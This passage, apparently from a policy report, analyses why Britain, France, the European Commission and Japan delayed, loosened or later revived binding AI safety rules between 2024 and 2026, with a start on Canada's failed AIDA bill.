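The government tabled an amendment only a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a modest measure to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests, and punish those that refused. She complained that parliament would have about one day to examine it.

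The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can use a clause's wide powers narrowly or not at all. The clause works through the services that the bill protects, so if an energy company relies on an AI model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier and bring it under the bill. That would be the first real power over frontier developers in British law, but it would apply to them only through their customers. It probably could not cover a new model that no customer has yet, which is the kind Labour originally wanted to test.

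In November, a committee of MPs found that the gap remained. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the committee first heard in October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, and then questioned representatives of four leading developers. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat.

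The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no legal power to obtain models for testing or to halt a dangerous release, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The committee noted that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation cannot settle what happens when a company thinks its model is safe and the institute disagrees. It called for targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

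Ministers in late 2026 were no longer playing down the danger. Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and Burnham told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. Yet the government did not revive the law it had dropped, so a lack of concern does not explain the law's absence in 2026, though that explanation could have seemed plausible in 2025.

### Was it disorder?

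The most ordinary explanation is administrative disorder. In two years, responsibility for the promised law moved from one technology secretary to another and then to a new prime minister, and the department in charge of it ceased to exist. Each change brought new officials and new priorities. The decision to add copyright also turned a short bill into a long one.

But the order of events suggests that disorder was not the main cause. The first delay came in the winter of 2024–25, when Starmer and Kyle were both in post and the department was intact. The cyber clause also shows how fast the government could move when it wanted to, since only a week separated Narayan's statement from the amendment. Disorder probably lengthened the delay, and it may explain why nobody revived the testing bill in the first half of 2026.

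Disorder in government has little to do with which party is in power. The Conservatives had three prime ministers in 2022, and Sunak created the science and technology department in another reorganisation in February 2023. A Conservative government would have avoided Burnham's upheaval but could easily have had its own.

### Was it growth?

The case for growth as a cause is stronger. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The possible gains are large for a country whose productivity has barely grown since 2008. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade.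 The committee calculates that the upper figure would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

Labour's view of AI as an economic opportunity also predates Trump's return to office. Ministers commissioned Clifford's plan in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and his order on AI was in force.

Still, Labour promised the testing law in a manifesto that already made growth its first priority, so something must have later persuaded ministers that they could not have both. The committee still thinks they can. It argues that people and businesses will be slow to use AI they do not trust, so safety rules would speed up adoption. This is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system. It is less clear that buyers would care whether the institute had tested the underlying model under a legal duty or a voluntary agreement.

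A Conservative government would have faced the same pressure, and Sunak had already given in to it. His white paper described its approach as "pro-innovation" in the title.

### Was it fear of Washington?

Fear of Washington is the obvious possible explanation for why the government delayed the bill after promising it in the manifesto. Trump won in November 2024, and by the following February the government had joined the Americans in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, renamed its AI Safety Institute and put off the bill. Starmer also wanted to protect British exporters from American tariffs. Sources told the Guardian that the government delayed the bill partly to align with Trump, and Rachovitsa draws the same conclusion from the public record.

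The government did not mention pressure from Washington when it explained the delay, but giving in to that pressure would have been as embarrassing in London as in Brussels. Anonymous sources have their own motives, though, and someone inside government who wanted the law would have had good reason to blame Trump.

Labour was also willing to confront American technology companies over other harms. In his October speech, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, for announcing a social media ban for children under 16, and for standing up to "the richest man in the world". These measures directly affect American companies, so if fear of Washington were enough to stop any rule those companies disliked, Labour should have avoided these too.

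One difference is that voters can see the harm in a fake nude image, and a government that ignores it loses support. A duty to test unreleased models protects people from something that may never happen, so even moderate American displeasure could be enough to stop it. On this view, Washington's influence was decisive only for measures that had weak support at home.

A Conservative government would have been just as exposed to American tariffs. It might have complied more willingly, since right-wing governments have fewer supporters who resent pleasing Trump.

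### Could a law have cost Britain access to frontier models?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that if Britain regulated AI by law, the danger was that it "lost access to the frontier models". Ministers had rarely given this reason so openly. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

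The argument works only if a company would rather leave Britain than obey British law. That is possible because Britain is a small part of the world market and the companies that matter are foreign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American. A company that found a testing duty slow or intrusive could launch in the United States first and reach Britain months later, or never. British businesses would then have older models than their competitors. The people who defend British networks would also have older models, which is Smith's main worry because frontier models are now the best tools for finding flaws in software.

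Because Britain's market is small, an AI law there could fail to change how companies build their models and still lead them to stop serving the country.

Smith cites the best available numbers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. She presents this as the effect of regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent must come from other laws, such as those on data protection, or from commercial choices. The EU's figure is only four points higher, even though it has the AI Act and many other additional rules. If a British law had the same effect as all of those rules together, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all.

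That is a real disadvantage, but far from being cut off. The comparison could understate the danger to Britain, because the EU has more than six times as many people and companies will put up with more to sell there. A single withheld model could also matter more than many late ones if it were the best at finding security flaws. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that a narrow testing duty would lose Britain access to frontier models.

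Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with imported cars and medicines. The comparison is imperfect, since a country that loses one carmaker can buy from twenty others, while only a few companies make frontier models and their products improve every few months. Byrne's point does answer the claim that no single country could pass such a law, but how the companies would respond remains uncertain.

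According to the Guardian, as Constantin relays it, officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Companies share unreleased models with the institute partly because its findings carry no penalty. If it had to pass those findings to a regulator that could block a launch, a company might stop sharing models before release, and a British court could do little about a model that existed only on servers in California. Without early access, the institute couldn't warn the government about a dangerous capability before the public had it.

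The voluntary arrangement is not secure either. In his October statement, Narayan told parliament that the government had spent weeks in talks with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to unreleased models for the institute. The talks succeeded, and he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under evaluation. But Britain had no frontier law at the time, so going without one had not been enough to secure access. American officials took part in the talks, which also suggests that companies do not decide on access alone. Dependence on American firms and fear of the American government are partly the same problem, and British evidence cannot fully separate them.

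Dependence on AI companies for access to their models explains the refusals of 2026 better than the other reasons, because it can hold back even a government that openly believes the danger is serious. Its role in the first delay is less certain. In early 2025 ministers worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies, but that was a fear of losing investment rather than access. A company can cancel a data centre and still sell its model to British customers. Concern about access seems to have grown as the models became more useful, especially for cyber defence.

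A Conservative government would have faced the same American companies with the same small market to bargain with. The clearest differences between the parties were that Labour was readier to promise a law, which it did in its manifesto, and that it faced more pressure from its own MPs, several of whom kept demanding one after ministers had given up. In government, both parties left frontier developers free to decide whether Britain could test their models.

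## Why did France and the European Commission loosen rules they had helped to write?

Labour in Britain dropped a law it had only promised, whereas France and the European Commission helped to write the EU's AI Act, the first broad law on AI anywhere, and later worked to loosen it. Neither France nor the Commission changed leaders in between. Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since December 2019.

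France turned first, in 2023. The Commission's turn came later but did more to change the law.

### What France proposed in 2022

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 focused on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and paid little attention to general-purpose models, which have many uses. Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between national governments, suggested that companies should have no duties merely for putting such a system on the market. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, objected in the New Statesman that this "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who probably could not inspect the model or fix it.

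France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian draft in May. Its proposal, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), covered any system whose maker intended it for general functions such as recognising images, answering questions or translating. It made no difference whether the maker released the system as open source, or as a trained model for others to adapt. If customers might use the system for a high-risk purpose, the maker would have to

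- manage the risks and check the quality of the training data;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- give companies building on the system the information they needed to obey the law.

Makers would assess their own compliance, and the exceptions were generous. A company could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt from these duties.

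France may have been less keen on the rules than its part in writing them suggests. It was chairing the Council, and the chair drafts on behalf of all the governments, so the text was partly a compromise. In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), French officials told the other governments that they had also made many of the requirements for high-risk systems "less stringent or burdensome" and had reduced the penalties for small firms. They explained the general-purpose rules as a fair division of responsibility between companies and did not mention catastrophic risk.

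Still, France's digital minister, Cédric O (O is his full surname), wanted tougher rules than the American ones. He said at a technology conference in New York that year that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept a resulting gap between European and American law. The quotation comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and quoted him alongside an account of what he did next.

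### The joint paper of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mistral, a Paris company that builds general-purpose models, was founded in April 2023, and Kraus lists O as a co-founder. Mistral raised €105 million that June, the same month the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the makers of foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt for their own products. National governments then had to agree a final text with the Parliament.

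On 9 November those talks nearly collapsed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), France, Germany and Italy made a "sudden U-turn" at a meeting of national officials and opposed regulating foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on the three governments' joint paper eleven days later.

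Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) mainly argues that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to produce a model card describing each model's size, intended use, limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body could check the cards but would impose no sanctions at first. It could impose them later only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting themselves and a further study supported penalties.

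The three governments still accepted regulation of general-purpose *systems*, the finished products that people use, but they objected to regulating the models underlying them. France's 2022 text had covered both, so France reversed its position only on regulating models, the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI.

The United States can hardly have caused this, because its influence at the time favored more duties for developers. Joe Biden had signed his executive order on AI ten days before the meeting, and all three governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the week before.

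Party does not explain it well either. Macron is a centrist. Social Democrats led the German government, and its economy minister, the Green politician Robert Habeck, argued publicly for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI. Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy was well to the right of both. The three governments wrote the paper together, so this was closer to one decision than three, but a Green, a centrist and a right-wing nationalist could all support it.

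### Mistral and the former minister

Mistral had remarkable access to senior officials for a company with 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the president's office had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before.

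O also helped to organise an open letter from European companies against the Act, sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and warned that the law "could kill Mistral". France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his stake in Mistral had gained him €23 million. PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly, speaking in the Senate, accused O and the company of influencing the government's position to weaken the law. This is a politician's accusation, but it came from a centrist rather than from one of Macron's opponents on the left.

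All this shows that Mistral had the means to influence the government. It is harder to show that Mistral changed the government's mind, because Macron had promoted French start-ups since 2017 and may not have needed much persuading.

O's warning is also puzzling because, under the text that France proposed in 2022, a firm of 22 people would almost certainly have counted as small and had none of the new duties. Parliament's version was different, and Mistral intended to grow, so it would have lost the exemption just as it succeeded. But if France had only wanted to protect a start-up, it could have defended its earlier exemption. Instead, it asked for much broader relief, which would have covered OpenAI and Google as well.

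A simpler account is that France wanted to help its own companies throughout. In 2022 nearly all the important general-purpose models were American, and French firms were customers who built on them. Putting duties on the models' makers did France little harm and protected those customers from liability. By late 2023 France had a maker of its own, so the same aim led to the opposite policy. This is an inference, but it fits the officials' own explanation of the 2022 text better than the idea that France first feared advanced AI and then became less afraid.

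The case for a sovereign European champion soon looked weaker. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the deal had taken "some months of work". That timing means Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). The sum was small, and a start-up short of computing power has good reasons to deal with an American supplier. But the deal suggests that the French government was less able than it hoped to separate European interests from American ones.

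France then lost on its main point. The final Act, agreed in December 2023, puts binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful, the two-tier approach the joint paper had opposed. But opponents of regulation succeeded in removing much of what Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". Corporate Europe Observatory reads that as proof that industry won, but it could also be evidence that binding duties were never as threatening as O had claimed.

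### Macron's €109 billion

On the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. He compared this, relative to the size of the country, with Stargate, the American project that promised to spend $500 billion on data centres. Most of the money for France was private, and much of it was to come from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. At the summit, Macron promised that Europe would simplify its rules and bring them back in line with the rest of the world.

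This fits Lindblom's argument about governments and investors. Macron had just asked foreign investors for €109 billion, which gave him a strong reason to promise them simpler rules. He also had few other ways to raise the money. Fortune (2025) described his government that January as "in shambles" and reported that European capital markets were far behind American ones and that Mistral needed much more capital and many more customers.

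Other governments wanted growth too. *The New French Way of AI Policy*, a commentary on the summit, proposed Poland as a natural ally for France, if the French government meant what it had said there. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, had just written that "the revolt against regulation is inevitable", and he soon put an entrepreneur in charge of planning deregulation.

By then conservatives had served in Macron's governments, and Trump was back in the White House. These changes could have made Macron bolder, but they cannot have started a policy that France had been pursuing since November 2023.

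### Draghi's diagnosis and what the Commission did with it

The Commission's change of direction has a different origin, a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. Von der Leyen requested it in September 2023 from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. He published it a year later as *The Future of European Competitiveness*.

Draghi started from the gap in income per person between the EU and the United States. He attributed about 70 per cent of it to lower productivity, and found that technology accounted for most of the difference in productivity growth. Europe had largely missed the internet boom and risked missing AI too, since American companies had developed about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017. He thought European firms with good ideas failed to grow because they faced a market divided along national lines,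 investors with too little money or appetite for risk, and burdensome, overlapping rules, including the AI Act and the EU's data protection law.

His remedies were equally broad. The most expensive was extra investment of at least €750 billion to €800 billion a year, partly funded by joint European borrowing.

The Commission built its programme for von der Leyen's second term around this diagnosis. In January 2025, its Competitiveness Compass plan promised to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least a quarter, and by more for small firms. Draghi had also called for joint borrowing, but that needs national governments to agree on money, which they rarely do, while the Commission can propose to loosen a rule whenever it likes. So the Commission acted fastest on his advice about regulation, though he did not necessarily think it mattered most.

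The Commission also spent on AI through its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which aimed to build large computing centres, give companies better access to data and train more specialists. The plan was part of an effort to raise €200 billion in public and private investment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still presents the plan and the law as parts of one package. Growth became a second aim beside safety, and in 2025 growth received the new money and new proposals.

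The European Commission asked Draghi for his report while Biden was president, and he delivered it two months before Trump's election victory. American pressure on EU digital rules added to the economic argument already made in that report.

### The end of the liability directive

The Commission first dropped the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022. Under ordinary law, someone who believes a company's hiring system rejected them unfairly must prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the rejection. That is very difficult if nobody outside the company can see how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the harmful result, unless the company showed otherwise.

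In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Because the announcement coincided with the Paris summit, it looked like a concession to the Americans, but Kraus notes that France was questioning the directive well before Trump's election.

The EU had also updated its defective products law in 2024 to cover software. People can use that law without proving fault if an AI system injures them or damages their property, but it is of little help to the rejected job applicant. The withdrawal therefore left a gap, mainly for discrimination and similar harms.

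### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those duties and left others where they were.

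| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
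| Ban on "nudifier" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Some of the loosening was permanent. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. Companies have less to declare in the public register when their system is on the list of sensitive uses but they judge it not to be high-risk.

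Other changes made the law stricter. The new ban covers AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, gained sole authority over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines and, with a few exceptions, over AI products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can investigate, inspect and fine companies, and it can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to force them to cooperate.

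### What it left alone

Lawmakers did not change the substance of the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Every developer has to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties for models above a certain level of capability, which the law presumes a model has reached if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, on schedule, the AI Office gained the power to fine companies that fail to comply.

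In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only GPT-4 met the threshold. The rule seemed to apply to almost no models when Mistral's chief executive called it manageable, but many models have passed the threshold since, so it now covers a large share of frontier models.

A code of practice helps developers follow these duties. Under the amendment, the Commission can no longer make that code binding through a legal act and will only assess whether it is adequate. The duties themselves remain binding.

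Trump removed a reporting duty for the largest models, and Labour never created the testing duty it had promised, but the EU kept both testing and incident reporting in law throughout its "simplification". The rules it postponed deal mostly with unfair or unsafe uses of ordinary AI. Those uses cause serious harm, but they are further from the catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley.

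### Retreat or delay

The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't finished. A harmonised standard turns a vague legal requirement, such as "accurate" or "robust", into specific steps, and the law presumes that a company following those steps complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. If the duties had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to comply before any standard was finished.

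Many national authorities were not ready either. Lawmakers gave both reasons in the regulation, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the result as helping companies while maintaining the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach".

Raposo (2026), who wanted a retreat, also thought that little had changed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus was a missed chance to fix this. She recognised Draghi's concerns in the talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction", but found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only bought itself time.

 

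But the delay will let some high-risk systems avoid the new duties for years, even though lawmakers justified it as temporary. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Moving the start date by sixteen months extends that exemption to everything launched in the meantime. If a company sells one copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool after December without meeting the new duties. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption at their next major redesign, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

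The missing standards are also only a partial explanation. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It still applied the duties for those models and offered developers the code of practice as a guide. It could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, although that would have been harder because they range from exam software to surgical robots and come from thousands of companies instead of a few dozen.

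The weaker duty on staff knowledge and the shorter entries in the register follow from the wish to reduce burdens on business and have nothing to do with late standards.

The omnibus was partly a delay that the EU had caused itself and partly a real but modest loosening of the rules. The withdrawal of the liability directive was a clearer retreat. The EU hardly weakened its law on frontier models.

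The pattern fits the argument, drawn from Przeworski and Wallerstein, that pending rules are more exposed to economic pressure than settled ones. The Commission abandoned the directive, which had not passed. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which had passed but did not yet apply. The duties for general-purpose models and the first eight bans were already in force and stayed in place. The duty on staff knowledge does not fit the pattern, because it had applied since February 2025. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule gain less if it is removed, and may even prefer that their competitors have to pay too.

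### Did the 2024 elections matter?

Party politics could still explain the change in Brussels. The European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 election. Greens and liberals lost many seats, while parties to the right of von der Leyen's centre-right European People's Party gained seats. The People's Party could now, on paper, form a majority with those parties and without the Socialists, which it could not do before. Socialists who wanted to influence a law therefore had a reason to accept more deregulation than they liked. The timing also fits, since the Commission's withdrawals and amendments all came after the vote.

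But the People's Party was the largest group both before and after the election. A Commission president from that party proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the old Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Many right-wing politicians voted for the strictest AI rules in the world, which is hard to explain if they naturally oppose such rules. Von der Leyen had also asked Draghi for his report nine months before the election.

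The new Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The People's Party and the groups to its right hold roughly 375 seats, so even if all their members voted yes, dozens of the votes in favour must have come from other members. The abstentions suggest unease, but few members were willing to vote against.

The election probably affected how far the changes went. A Parliament with more Greens and Socialists might have insisted on a shorter delay, or closed the exemption for systems launched in the meantime. But it would still have faced an August deadline with no finished standards, and a Commission president who had already decided that Europe's main problem was slow growth.

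## Do Japan, Canada and other countries fit the pattern?

Japan and Canada are usually listed among the governments that turned away from AI safety in 2025, but neither is a clear example. Japan's ruling party had considered strict rules for only about a year before the government dropped them. Canada's bill died because the prime minister suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI. South Korea, Australia and China are listed less often, but they are useful for comparison because we can't determine why governments turned away from AI safety by studying only those that did.

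### Japan's plan to regulate frontier models

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which is conservative despite its name, has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor, working with the party's AI project team, proposed a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". It covered only developers of the most powerful models and left out start-ups. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), these developers would have had seven duties:

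- test their models for safety in especially risky areas, using outsiders as well as their own staff;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- protect unpublished model weights from theft;
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- disclose what their models can and cannot do;
- support research on AI's risks to society.

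Industry bodies would have settled the details, such as how often to run red-team tests. Developers would have had to report regularly to the government or its new safety institute, and those who failed to report or disobeyed an order would have faced fines or criminal penalties.

殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024) argued in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, the slides presenting the draft, that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate frontier models by law. That is a reason to keep up with other countries, and it no longer applies when those countries stop moving toward regulation.

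Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* described the ruling party's plan to propose a law that year, with penalties for model developers such as OpenAI. In May a team in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, also recommended new rules for large models.

### How the plan faded

Japan's first sign of hesitation came on 1 August 2024, when Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, said any new law would be friendly to business and innovation, according to Japan Up Close (2024). On 26 December a government panel adopted an interim report that abandoned the idea of special rules for large models. Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024) quotes the report's main principle, that the law should regulate only where companies cannot be expected to act on their own.

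Hiroki Habuka, in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, gives several reasons for the change. Nobody could yet measure the safety of advanced models well. Other countries, above all the United States, were loosening their plans. The LDP had also lost its majority in the October 2024 election, so any ambitious bill would have struggled in a divided parliament.

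One of Habuka's reasons is the precedent set by Trump's repeal of Biden's order, but the panel adopted its report almost four weeks before the repeal. Officials may have expected the repeal, since Trump had promised it in his campaign and had already won the election. DeepSeek is easier to rule out because, as Habuka notes, the panel had rejected the rules before the company's R1 model alarmed anyone.

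### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The text, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), is mostly about growth. It set up a headquarters of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and required the government to write a national AI plan, train specialists and share computing facilities. One of its basic principles is to make the country's AI industry more competitive internationally.

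Much less of the Act is about safety. It acknowledges that misuse of AI can help criminals, leak personal data and infringe copyright. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 says companies "must cooperate" with government measures, but there is no penalty for refusing. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations, which is the strongest measure it has.

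### Was this a retreat?

There is a good case that Japan carried on as before. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* presents voluntary guidance as Japan's settled approach, rooted in its culture and society. The code that Japan persuaded the G7 to adopt in 2023 was also voluntary. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces the aim of being the world's "most AI-friendly country" to a 2024 white paper, from the same year the LDP was discussing criminal penalties. It also links the Act to a long-standing worry that Japanese companies were investing little in AI and using it less than their competitors.

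But the plans of early 2024 were serious. The ruling party and the Cabinet Office both supported binding rules, and both had dropped them by the end of the year. It seems fairest to say that Japan retreated from a plan and returned to its usual approach. It did not loosen any law, and because it previously had no AI law at all, the Promotion Act gave the government slightly more authority over AI companies. Counting Japan as a full retreat, alongside the revocation of Biden's reporting duty, overstates how similar the governments were.

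### Penalties return under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi, from the right of the LDP, became prime minister in October 2025. Her government began to build up Japan's safety institute and then to draft penalties. If right-wing governments retreat from AI safety, she should have loosened policy further.

In December 2025 a committee of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party issued an urgent proposal to strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute, with Britain's as the benchmark (自由民主党, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, 2025). The committee wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to evaluate frontier models before release. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister planned to expand the institute towards about 200 staff. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that by June 2026 officials were revising the six-month-old national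 AI plan because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks.

A government working group began reviewing the Promotion Act in October 2026. Its members thought Article 16 was only partly effective, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One problem was that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations, as one would expect when the duty to cooperate carries no penalty.

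The group's outline, published on 18 November, would apply to providers of AI that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), these providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. A company could be punished for refusing to report or for disobeying an order to fix a problem, but not merely for building something unsafe. Foreign companies would also be covered if enough people in Japan used their services.

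This is very close to the draft of February 2024, which also included penalties for disobedience and failure to report. Three of the five people who wrote that draft, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the professor Naoto Ikegai, sit on the seven-member working group, which helps explain the resemblance.

Companies disagreed about the plan. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried mainly that the law would burden domestic companies while foreign ones escaped it.

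On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel turned the outline into the framework of a bill, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, Faisal (2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term at one year. The fine is small for a company the size of Google, so inspections and orders would probably matter more. Parliament has not yet received the bill.

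Meanwhile, Takaichi has kept promoting AI. The working group wrote that Japan's basic policy of encouraging AI did not need to change. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government will review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make AI easier to use. Takaichi called for closer cooperation at a meeting on AI security that France hosted in November, but she did not sign the closing document, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

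Japan planned binding AI rules, dropped them and later took them up again, all under the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). A change of governing party therefore cannot explain any of these shifts, though the LDP's loss of its majority may have contributed to the decision to drop the rules.

### How Canada's bill died

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. It was part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor whether their measures worked, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the government if it was likely to cause serious harm. In late 2023 the minister in charge proposed further duties for general-purpose systems.

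The bill provided for a new commissioner to enforce the law and up to five years in prison for offences that caused serious harm, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. The bill did not apply to government institutions or national security.

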